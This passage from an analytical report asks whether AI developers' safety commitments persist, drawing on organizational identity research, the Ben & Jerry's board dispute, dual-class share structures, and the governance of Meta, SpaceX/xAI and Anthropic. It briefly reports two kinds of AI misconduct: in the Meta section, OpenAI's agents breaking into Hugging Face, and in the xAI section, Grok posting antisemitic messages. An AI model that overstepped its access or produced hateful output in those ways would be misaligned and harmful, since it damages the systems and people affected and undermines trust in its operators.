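These results all concern performance or company behavior in general, and none measures willingness to give up revenue for safety. Research since 2024 has added better evidence on deaths, pay and ownership, but no published study appears to link changes of chief executive at AI developers to later changes in safety. AI developers are too few for the usual methods. Cohn and colleagues needed more than a hundred companies to detect a change of 11 to 15 percent in an event that affected one worker in fifteen each year. Major decisions to delay a model are much rarer, and outsiders hear about only some of them.

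The leading developers have also rarely changed chief executives. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding, and Altman has run OpenAI since 2019 except for a few days. The regression therefore cannot separate Amodei's effect from Anthropic's, however many models the company holds back.

Bertrand and Schoar relied on moves like Amodei's from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI's restraint over GPT-2 while he was there, and Anthropic's over Claude, could reflect a style he brought with him. But several colleagues moved too, and together they founded Anthropic around views they already held. Even with data on more than 500 managers, economists disagree about whether managers carry their styles between firms, so this single case supports only a modest presumption that Amodei would be as cautious at another company, or that Anthropic would be less cautious without him.

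## Research on organizational identity and founding imprints

Bertrand and Schoar's regression can show that part of a company's conduct stays the same when its managers change, but not why. Some researchers look for the explanation in members' beliefs about their organization, and others in the circumstances of its founding.

### A lasting label and a changing meaning

Organizational identity is what members take to be central, distinctive and enduring about their organization, a definition that goes back to Albert and Whetten's *Organizational identity* (1985). Without its central traits, the organization would be a different kind of thing, and its distinctive traits set it apart from similar organizations. Talking About Organizations' *Stuart Albert* describes endurance as a claim of continuity that ties the present organization to its history.

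Safety would be part of an AI developer's identity if its employees thought it would be a different company without it, believed that rivals lacked it, and expected it to last. These criteria concern only what employees believe, so a company could meet all three and still release a dangerous product.

Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000) argued in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability* that identity does not endure, because members keep using the same words to describe their organization while the meaning of the words shifts. The shift often begins when members discover that outsiders see the organization differently from how they do. Members then try to correct the outsiders' impression or revise their own understanding. Gioia and his co-authors thought this shift useful because it lets an organization adapt without its members feeling that they have betrayed it.

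Suppose a developer in its early years takes "safety" to mean withholding a model until researchers understand it, and five years later takes it to mean releasing the model and watching for misuse. Employees from both periods could sincerely say in a survey that safety is central to the company, and the survey would not detect the change. Google likewise kept the name of its AI Principles in 2025 when it removed their ban on weapons.

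Whetten defended the original criteria in 2006, arguing that an organization's enduring traits are the ones its members treat as binding, and that these traits matter most when it must choose between very different paths. On his view, a delay that loses revenue is better evidence of identity than a mission statement. This idea of identity resembles a costly signal, except that Whetten expected the trait to belong to the organization.

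### Homeless people at the bus terminal

Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich showed how identity can affect what an organization does. In *Keeping an Eye on the Mirror* (1991), they traced how the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey responded to homeless people in its buildings between 1982 and early 1989. The Port Authority is a public agency that runs airports, bridges, tunnels and Manhattan's main bus terminal. Dutton and Dukerich interviewed 25 employees and read internal memos, speeches and press coverage.

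Employees of the Port Authority described it as a professional body with technical expertise, badly suited to social work, so it first treated homelessness as a matter for the police, who moved people on. But employees also described the agency as ethical and first-class, and that belief made the old response hard to accept as the number of homeless people grew and newspapers portrayed the agency as heartless. By the late 1980s the Port Authority was helping to set up drop-in centers, although its managers still insisted that it was not in the social service business.

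The same beliefs therefore supported doing little in 1982 and much more in 1988. An observer who knows that a company's staff think of themselves as careful could not predict from this what they will do about a new kind of risk, but might be better able to predict which criticisms they will find unbearable.

Dutton and Dukerich studied one agency, and their evidence cannot separate the effect of identity from that of other pressures. Travelers complained about the terminal, and ordinary concern for customers could have produced some of the same spending. The agency also changed executive directors partway through the period they studied, when Stephen Berger took over in 1985.

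### What founders leave behind

Imprinting is the lasting effect of founding choices and conditions on an organization. The idea comes from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), although later writers named it. Stinchcombe noticed that industries kept features of the period in which they arose. Those that predated the modern factory, for example, still relied more heavily on unpaid family workers a century or more later.

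He gave three possible reasons for this persistence. The original arrangement may still be the most efficient. People with an interest in it, or an attachment to it, may defend it. Or the organization may face too little competition to need a better one. Only the first would protect a safety practice in a competitive industry without anyone defending it. OpenAI's nonprofit control survived in 2025 for something like the second reason, since two attorneys general defended it.

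Stinchcombe compared whole industries, so his evidence cannot show that an individual firm keeps its founders' habits. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies came closer to testing that. From the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan, Diane Burton and colleagues followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. Each company had at least ten employees and was no more than about ten years old when it entered the sample. They asked a founder how he or she had originally thought about employing people, and the current chief executive how he or she thought about it now.

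Founders' answers differed on why employees would stay, how the company would choose them, and how it would coordinate their work. Most answers matched or came close to one of five combinations.

| Employment model | Why people stay | Whom the company hires | What coordinates the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | People with exceptional potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the skills for a task | Colleagues |
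| Commitment | Attachment to the company | People who fit its culture | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the skills for a role | Formal rules |
| Autocracy | Pay | People with the skills for a task | Direct supervision |

The engineering model was the most common. The founders' choice of model still had effects years later. In a 1999 paper, Baron, Hannan and Burton reported that companies founded on the bureaucratic model went on to employ more managers and administrators than comparable companies founded on the commitment model.

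Yet a substantial share of the companies had changed at least part of their model within a few years. In *Labor Pains* (2001), the same three researchers found that more employees left after such a change, and that the extra departures hurt later performance. The longest-serving employees were disproportionately likely to leave, which the researchers attributed to disenchantment because the company was no longer the kind they had joined.

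That pattern means a change in one possible sender of a safety signal can lead to changes in another. A new chief executive who alters how the company hires and manages people may drive out the early employees, who would otherwise have taught its habits to newcomers. The half-life calculation treated turnover in control as a steady yearly risk, but if one replacement makes others more likely, a company's conduct may hold for years and then change quickly.

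The Stanford measures rely on founders' memories of their original plans. A founder who was still in charge may have remembered intentions that matched the present company, which would exaggerate continuity. Where a new chief executive answered the second set of questions, differences in how the two people talk could be mistaken for a change in the company. The models also concern only employment, and a company could keep hiring for cultural fit long after it had stopped testing its products properly.

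### Ben & Jerry's and the terms of its sale

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker that Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started in 1978, is one of the longest tests of whether a founding disposition persists. In 1988 it adopted a three-part mission to make excellent ice cream, give shareholders a reasonable return, and contribute to the community. The last part came to include outspoken political campaigns. Such campaigns differ from product safety, but both can require a company to give up sales or goodwill for something its leaders value.

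Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. In *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012), Antony Page and Robert Katz argue that the directors could have refused Unilever's generous bid. They describe the belief that corporate law forced the sale as a popular legend. If they are right, the founders and directors gave up control by choice and relied on the terms of the sale to protect the mission.

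The terms of Unilever's merger with Ben & Jerry's were unusual. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (Van den Hoek, 2025) explains that the merger agreement created an independent board, made up mostly of Ben & Jerry's appointees, with exclusive authority to protect the brand and its social mission. Outgoing members chose their successors. Unilever ran the finances and operations. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

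In the copy of the agreement that Cohen (2022) attached to a court declaration, Unilever's American subsidiary also claims to be "uniquely positioned" to further the three-part mission. A buyer with no interest in the mission could have made that claim just as easily. Giving the board's seats to people Unilever could not choose was a more informative signal, because it limited what Unilever could do later.

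For two decades the arrangement seemed to work. The company campaigned on climate change, migrants' rights and racial justice. It expanded from four countries to more than 40, and its revenue rose more than fivefold, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026).

### The West Bank decision and its aftermath

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Cohen and Greenfield publicly supported the decision but had not made it, since they had given up control in 2000. Several American states then sold or restricted their investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who could keep supplying the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's sued, and in its *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022) presented the dispute as being about the board's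 autonomy. The two sides settled that year.

In a second lawsuit, filed in November 2024, Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of blocking its statements on the war in Gaza. It later accused Unilever of suppressing planned criticism of President Donald Trump and ousting a chief executive who supported the activism. It also claimed that Unilever had not paid $4.5 million promised in the 2022 settlement. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

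Greenfield left in protest in September 2025. In his resignation letter, quoted by Fortune (2025), he credited the merger agreement with more than 20 years of independence and wrote that this independence was now gone. That December Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Marrow reported in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Unilever kept a 19.9 percent stake.

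The new parent soon introduced a code of conduct for the independent board and a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that the remaining two were both linked to Magnum or Unilever.

It is disputed whether the agreement permitted this. According to a court filing, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), the agreement bars the owner from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors request it in writing. Magnum could reply that a term limit is a condition of eligibility, not a removal. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement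 gave neither these directors nor the company's charitable foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over appointments and removals. But he let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules.

Days later, the company named three new independent directors with experience in areas including civil rights, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen objected that the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In October the founders were exploring a deal to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares, but Magnum said the business "is not for sale" (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand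 from Magnum*). The foundation, which lost its funding in 2025 and its office in July 2026, expects to suspend operations at the end of December unless it wins in court.

### The owners' case

Magnum says the mission is intact and that it has only brought Ben & Jerry's governance up to ordinary standards. Term limits are common on corporate boards, and directors who choose their own successors can become unaccountable. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that a Unilever audit in April 2025 found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls at the foundation. Magnum says it remains "firmly committed" to paying for the foundation's work, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026).

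In counterclaims filed in September, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive conduct, of appointing friends to the board, and of channeling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the accusations character assassination provoked by her advocacy for Palestinian rights, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Conflicts of interest would be a good reason to replace particular directors or trustees, but a weaker reason for a rule that removed most of a board while it was suing the owner.

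Magnum told Bloomberg that Ben & Jerry's had recently spoken out on immigration enforcement, the conflict in Iran and freedom of speech, and had supported No Kings Day, a protest aimed at Trump. Cohen's statement that Magnum has forbidden criticism of Trump therefore seems too strong for 2026, even if the alleged suppression in early 2025 took place. Jochanan Senf, who spent years at Unilever before becoming chief executive of Ben & Jerry's in 2025, told Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, that the company could run "a three-part mission business" under Magnum.

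Gioia and colleagues' argument applies here because both sides use the same label, "social mission." To Cohen, it means taking stands that not everyone agrees with. Senf emphasizes support for refugees and measurable benefits for farmers. An observer who checked only whether Ben & Jerry's still had a three-part mission would report that the mission had lasted 38 years.

### Contract, founders, staff or brand value

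The brand's value probably best explains the long quiet period. Activism helped to distinguish Ben & Jerry's from other expensive ice cream, so an owner interested only in profit had reason to leave the activism alone. In 2024 Ben & Jerry's brought in €1.1 billion of the €8.3 billion in revenue at Unilever's ice cream unit. Serious conflict began with the West Bank decision, because much of the damage fell on the parent's relations with investors and governments, while any benefit went to the Ben & Jerry's brand.

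The contract, rather than brand value, explains how the company could make that decision, because it gave the choice to directors whom Unilever had not appointed. It also delayed the owner's response. Unilever and Magnum needed about four and a half years from the West Bank announcement to replace most of the board, whereas an ordinary parent company could have replaced a subsidiary's directors in a day.

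Van den Hoek concluded in spring 2025 that control over board seats had protected the mission far better than contractual promises. The promised payments and the foundation's funding did fail first. But a right to choose directors gives less protection if someone else can decide who qualifies, and within a year of her article the owner's new eligibility rules had emptied most of the protected seats. The difference was therefore smaller than it had appeared when she wrote.

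The founders contributed mainly through the agreement they negotiated and the example they set. Cohen has long had no formal role, according to Senf, though his campaign has attracted more than 130,000 supporters. The directors of 2021 took a more expensive stand than any the founders had taken, which suggests that letting board members choose their successors had preserved or even strengthened the founders' disposition.

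Evidence about the staff is thinner. The chief executive who left in 2025 had worked there for more than 30 years, starting as a tour guide, and van den Hoek cites a Forbes report that employees walked out over his departure. The walkout did not bring him back. However strongly they feel, employees of an ice cream company have less leverage than OpenAI's staff had in November 2023.

Customers have not punished Ben & Jerry's owner, Magnum, so far. Magnum reports that sales grew 9 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Perhaps the mission matters less to buyers than the founders believe, or buyers have not followed the dispute, or they think Magnum is right. If sales hold up whatever Magnum does to the board, protecting the brand's value will give it little reason to restore the board's independence. An AI developer's customers would have even more trouble noticing a decline in safety, since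 Ben & Jerry's political statements are at least public.

### How long traits last, and the missing failures

Ben & Jerry's was sold more than 26 years ago, but most of that time provides little evidence about persistence under pressure, because for 21 years the mission rarely required much sacrifice from the owner. The period that resembles a hard safety decision began in 2021, and the original independent board lost its majority less than five years later. An observer in 2020 could reasonably have called the arrangement permanent.

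Identity research offers few better estimates. *The Identity Conundrum and an Expanded Framework of Organizational Identity* (2021) describes the field as uneven, particularly in studies that test hypotheses. Researchers usually study one organization in depth at a moment of crisis, as Dutton and Dukerich did. These studies are good at showing how members interpret a threat, but they cannot show how many comparable organizations would have behaved the same way, or for how long.

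Studying only survivors can also distort estimates of how often founding models last. Suppose that half of 100 new companies keep their founding model and half change it, and that 80 percent of those that keep it survive but only 40 percent of those that change it do. A researcher who arrives later will find 40 companies that kept the model and 20 that changed it, and conclude that founding models last in two-thirds of cases, when the true figure is half. The Stanford researchers reduced this problem by following their companies over time, but they could not include companies that had failed before the study began or had never reached ten employees. In their data, companies that changed their model did tend to fail more often.

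Studies of AI safety could be biased in the opposite direction. If careful AI developers run out of money more often than careless ones, some companies that kept their founders' caution will have disappeared. Companies that relaxed will then be overrepresented among the survivors, and a study of survivors would make a safety disposition look less durable than it was. The study would still correctly describe the companies whose products people use. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to list AI developers when they are founded and record each one's safety practices until it closes, is sold or changes course.

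## Founder control through shares with extra votes

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield gave up control when they sold Ben & Jerry's, so they could only protest when later owners remade its board. Founders can sell most of a company's stock and still keep control if they hold most of the votes. They usually do this with dual-class shares, in which one class of stock carries more votes per share than another.

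Dual-class share structures are increasingly common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did.

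### How a small stake keeps a majority

Suppose the founders own a fraction *f* of a company's stock, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else owns one-vote shares. The founders then have 10*f* votes for every 1 − *f* votes the others have. They hold a majority when 10*f* > 1 − *f*, or when *f* is greater than 1/11, about 9.1 percent. If the founders' shares have *n* votes each, the threshold is 1/(*n* + 1), so founders with twenty-vote shares would need just under 5 percent.

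Founders with 30 percent of the stock would have 81 percent of the votes if their shares carried ten votes each and all others carried one. They could sell two-thirds of their holding and still have 52.6 percent, assuming the sold shares converted to one-vote shares, as most charters require. Nobody can dismiss founders in this position without their consent.

### Clauses that end the extra votes

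A sunset clause ends the extra voting rights after a set time or event. There are three common triggers:

- **Time.** The extra votes expire on a fixed date. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other large investors, wants this to happen within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes for an extension.
- **Ownership.** The extra votes end when the founders' stake falls below a certain level, such as 10 percent of the stock.
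- **Departure.** The extra votes end when the founder dies, becomes incapacitated or stops running the company. Facebook, now Meta, proposed a clause of this kind for Mark Zuckerberg in 2016, as part of a plan to issue non-voting shares, but dropped the plan in 2017.

These triggers affect a safety signal differently. A time limit exposes the founder to investors who may want faster releases, even if the founder's views have not changed. An ownership limit keeps some of the founder's own money at risk. A departure clause leaves the founder in control until they leave, then lets ordinary shareholders choose later leaders, so the founder's exit changes both who runs the company and whom that person answers to. Without one, the votes may pass to the founder's heirs.

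### A vision that outsiders cannot check

The best-known defense of founder control is *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, by the law professors Goshen and Hamdani (2016). They use "vision" to mean any business strategy that the entrepreneur believes will earn more than the market rate of return. Investors may not share that belief, and the entrepreneur may be unable to prove it to them before the results arrive. An entrepreneur whom investors can dismiss might therefore have to abandon a good strategy halfway through.

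Goshen and Hamdani argue that controlling shareholders keep control to pursue a vision for making the whole company more valuable, and that all investors benefit in proportion to their holdings if it succeeds. This differs from the usual suspicion that controlling shareholders want power to take more than their share. Goshen and Hamdani conclude that the law should protect both the founder's control and the other shareholders.

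A founder who delays a product because caution will pay off in ten years fits this theory well. Investors see the lost revenue at once but cannot check whether the delay prevented an accident. The theory fits less well if the founder expects no financial return and wants only to reduce the danger to the public. Other shareholders then pay for a benefit that they do not receive in proportion to their holdings. Many people would approve of that choice, but they would need a different argument to justify it.

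### The objection to permanent control

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accepted that founder control might be worth having when a company goes public, but objected to making it permanent. A founder's skills can become outdated as the market changes, and a founder can sell stock and keep control while bearing less of the loss from bad decisions.

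Bebchuk and Kastiel also argued that founders will not voluntarily give up control when it stops being useful. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of the stock and values control at $200 million, and that ending the extra votes would make the company worth $1 billion more. The founder would gain only $100 million of that, so the founder refuses, even though the shareholders as a group would be better off. They proposed that dual-class structures expire after a fixed period unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them.

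Opponents of compulsory sunsets reply that investors can protect themselves. *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (2019) cites the variety of terms that companies offer, including many voluntary sunsets, as evidence that investors bargain effectively before a listing. It predicted that dual-class structures would become more common, but noted that less than 20 percent of new listings still used them. Ritter counted 41 percent for 2025, more than twice that share. Investors may have come to value founders more, or they may have lost bargaining power with the few most sought-after companies.

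### What happens as companies age

In most statistical studies, dual-class companies do well when young. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) compared American companies from 1980 to 2019 and found that those with dual-class shares had higher valuations when they went public. Some of its evidence suggests that the founders' vision and leadership account for the premium.

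The size of the premium and how it changes over time are less certain. An earlier version of the study, *The Life Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuations*, measured the premium with Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. At the end of the year in which they listed, dual-class companies had a Q on average 13 percent higher than similar companies with one class of stock. The premium then shrank and became a discount about six to nine years after listing. The summary of the published version says only that the premium tends to dissipate. Cremers and colleagues suggest that the gap between founders' votes and their financial stakes may widen over time, giving founders less reason to act in other shareholders' interests.

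Kim and Michaely (2019) used voting-rights data from 1971 to 2015 and found a similar decline. Young dual-class companies traded at a premium and were at least as efficient as single-class counterparts, but mature ones fell behind in profit margins, innovation and labor productivity. Investors also paid more for shares with extra votes as companies aged, which suggests that control had become more useful for private benefit. Most sunset clauses that companies had adopted were ineffective. Kim and Michaely favored clauses based on the company's age, or a periodic right for holders of the low-vote shares to abolish the structure.

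Ritter's figures on returns, which go back to 1980 and cover the three years after each listing, look more favorable. Lichtenberg reports that technology companies with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points over those three years, while those with one class of stock fell 2.4 points behind. These results do not contradict a later decline, because three years is well within the period when the other studies also find that dual-class companies do well.

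None of these studies shows that founder control causes the early success. Investors may accept the structure only from founders who are already unusually promising. The studies also do not measure safety. A founder who gave up profit to protect the public would lower the company's valuation, and in this data could look like one who had grown careless with shareholders' money.

### A clearer signal from one person

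Founder control helps an observer tell whose disposition a safety signal reveals. If a controlling founder publicly orders a delay, investors and directors could not have forced it, though staff, customers and regulators still might have. The founder will also probably still be in charge for the next hard decision.

However, a delay is weaker evidence of a strong preference for safety when the founder who orders it owns only a small stake. Suppose a delay costs a company $10 billion more in profit than it earns in reputation. A sole owner would order it only if they valued the reduction in risk at more than $10 billion. A founder with 13.5 percent of the stock bears only $1.35 billion of the loss, so they would order it if they valued the reduction at more than $1.35 billion. The founder will therefore order more delays than an equally careful sole owner.

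Founder control can make a safety signal last longer by reducing turnover. In the half-life calculation, the signal lost half its value in about 3.2 years, given a 15 percent yearly chance of unseen turnover and a 5 percent yearly chance that the leader's type changes. If founder control cuts the chance of turnover to 2 percent, the half-life rises to about 9.7 years. Removing turnover altogether raises it only to 13.5 years, because the founder's type can still change.

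Such changes are hard for outsiders to detect. A company has to announce that its chief executive has left, but founders need not announce that they now worry less about a risk, and may not notice it themselves. New evidence can give them good reason to change their minds, but they can also be swayed by a rival's success, a large investment that needs to pay off, or years of releasing products without an accident. A founder who became careless would have to persuade an independent board or risk dismissal, whereas a founder with voting control can adopt a less cautious policy at once.

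A company's policy can change while its founders keep voting control, even if they have stepped back from management. Larry Page and Sergey Brin still held a majority of Alphabet's votes when Google removed its ban on AI weapons in 2025.

### Meta: Zuckerberg and open weights

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg held 60.8 percent of the votes on April 1, 2026. He controlled 99.8 percent of the shares that carry ten votes each, but his stake was only about 13.5 percent of all stock, based on the share counts. He could sell nearly a third of his shares and keep a majority of the votes.

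Other shareholders have tried to change this. Sponsors of a proposal for equal voting, listed in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, say that 84 percent of outside shareholders supported the idea in 2024. At Zuckerberg's present voting power, that would be only about a third of all votes. The board opposed a similar proposal in 2026, arguing that the structure lets Meta focus on the long term. It also opposed a request, described in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, to publish vote results by class of stock.

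Zuckerberg's statements about model weights are a test of whether such control keeps policy steady. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Meta cannot take them back after releasing them.

In the July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that releasing models openly would make AI safer because more people could examine them. He added that Meta, unlike some rivals, did not depend on selling access to its models. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

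Meta continued its open releases in August 2026 with the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower barriers to open models, the Hindustan Times reported. The following month he said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

These statements may reflect one consistent rule, applied to models whose abilities had changed. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg had already said that Meta would not release a model openly if its abilities changed in a way that made this irresponsible. But such an open-ended condition is compatible with almost any later decision, since Zuckerberg decides when a model has become too dangerous.

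Zuckerberg's greater caution about open release may also have a financial explanation. Meta was spending far more on AI by 2025, and giving away an expensive model helps competitors. The people who influenced him had also changed, which his control of the company could not prevent. Alexandr Wang arrived in June 2025 to lead Meta's work on advanced AI, and Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist and a prominent advocate of open models, announced his departure that November.

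The Muse delay is the closest of these acts to a costly safety signal, but it is hard to interpret. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so it supported his case that companies could manage the risks themselves. It also came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when any developer had commercial reasons to check its models more carefully. Judging how much Meta gave up would require knowing how long the delay lasted and how much revenue the company expected to lose.

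### SpaceX: control that Musk can keep with little stock

Elon Musk has even more secure control of SpaceX, which bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projected that he would have 82.3 percent of the votes after the company's stock market listing if the underwriters bought all the extra shares they were entitled to. They did, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

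Musk holds about 46 percent of the stock, based on the share counts in the filing. That includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that he will fully own only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions. He can already vote these shares, which carry about a fifth of all votes.

Musk can keep control without a majority of the total vote. Holders of the ten-vote shares, voting as a separate class, elect 51 percent of the directors, and only a majority of that class can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. If he sold most of his stock and the other holders of ten-vote shares kept theirs, he could still elect those directors and block his own removal with less than 4 percent of the company. He would then bear less than 4 percent of the financial loss from any decision, cautious or reckless.

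| | Meta, April 2026 | SpaceX, after the June 2026 listing |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's share of votes | 60.8% | 82.3% |
| Founder's share of stock | About 13.5% | About 46%, including unvested shares |
| Smallest stake that would let the founder elect most directors | About 9.1% | Under 4% |
| Time-based sunset clause | None | None |

The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter sent days before the listing, asked SpaceX to adopt a seven-year limit on the extra votes. It also objected to rules that would send most shareholder disputes to a Texas business court or to arbitration, and that would require shareholders to hold 3 percent of the stock before suing on the company's behalf. At the offering price of $135 a share, 3 percent was worth about $53 billion. A shareholder who believed that Musk had broken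 a safety promise would therefore have great difficulty enforcing it in court.

### xAI's promises and its record

Musk was publicly worried about AI when he founded xAI in 2023. That March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. When he introduced xAI in July, he said the safest approach was to build an AI that was "maximally curious" and sought the truth. xAI was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation.

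None of these signals required much sacrifice. xAI had no leading model to delay in 2023, and a pause would have held back its competitors. The legal status proved easy to remove. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped it by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI over claims that it had betrayed its public mission.

xAI's later record is poor. In 2024 it joined other developers in promising to publish a safety framework. It released a draft in February 2025 but missed its own May deadline for the final version. In July its chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages on X, and the company apologized. A day after those posts, xAI launched Grok 4 without the safety report that rivals usually publish with a major model. Early in 2026 it restricted Grok's image tools after users made sexualized pictures of real people, including children.

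Musk and xAI have, however, shown some willingness to accept rules. Musk supported a California bill on AI safety in August 2024, although many developers opposed it. xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI models in July 2025. The following month it published its finished framework and a report on Grok 4, but it did so after being criticized for not publishing them.

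Founder departures do not explain xAI's safety record well. xAI had twelve founders, including Musk, and six had left by February 2026. One of them, Igor Babuschkin, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. But most of the founders were still there when xAI dropped its benefit status, missed its deadline and launched Grok 4 without a safety report. Former employees told The Verge in February 2026 that safety work had little standing at the company. They spoke anonymously, and people who leave a company may be more critical than those who stay.

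Musk may have become less cautious once xAI had a product to sell, or he may always have understood safety to mean an AI that seeks the truth, which need not refuse dangerous or abusive requests. In that case, his disposition never changed, and observers who took his early statements as a promise of careful testing misread him. Either way, Musk controlled xAI before and after the merger, so investors did not force these decisions on a founder who wanted to be more careful.

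The SpaceX listing makes it harder for anyone else to change that policy while Musk is in charge, but does little to determine what happens afterward. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) ask in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* whether investors can be sure that Musk, then 54, will still be the right leader at 74 or 84. The ten-vote shares can pass to family members and certain trusts without losing their extra votes. The prospectus does not name the people who would inherit or manage them, so observers cannot yet assess those people's safety disposition.

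## Anthropic: founders, trust, employees and charter

The extra votes held by Anthropic's founders end once too few founders remain, and an independent trust keeps the power to choose most of the directors. Musk's extra votes at SpaceX, by contrast, can pass to heirs whom the prospectus does not name. Anthropic set out its governance structure in the registration statement it filed on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19.

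Anthropic's structure gives separate legal rights to several possible senders of a safety signal. The seven co-founders control one class of shares, a trust that selects most of the board holds another, and employees hold a third. The charter commits the firm itself to developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

### Five classes of shares

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
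|---|---|---|---|
| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors, with no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

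General votes decide most matters put to shareholders, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. The single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general votes, however much new stock Anthropic issues. According to Libnanews, the founders can also vote their own Class A shares as they please.

The trust fills four of the seven board seats. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a September draft of the filing, explains that Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three directors. Two of those three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board.

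The founders can therefore block a merger but cannot fill most of the board. The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to act through its four directors, who have enough votes to replace him.

Anthropic added the founders' share late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven versions of the filing and found no Class F share in the earliest, which Anthropic had submitted confidentially on June 1. Under that draft, public investors would have had much more say over mergers and the remaining directors. The founders may have wanted to protect the mission from those investors or to have power of their own alongside the trust's, and either motive would have led to the same share.

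The public benefit purpose is meant to outlast the founders and the trust. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the Class T stock. But those directors would decide how much weight to give the purpose, so a board with different priorities could satisfy the law with much less caution.

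### What happens as founders leave

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore control most general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted. Benjamin Mann, an early employee often called a co-founder, is not a member.

Founders can lose their membership by resigning, dying or selling too many shares, or the company can remove them for cause. The rule on selling keeps some of each member's own money at risk. As the membership shrinks, so does the number of people needed to control the share:

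| Eligible founders | Votes needed to direct Class F | Possible tie |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 3 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | None |

If the founders tie, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A shareholders, who in effect decide the matter. With three founders remaining, two of them could direct a majority of general votes, even if they owned very little stock.

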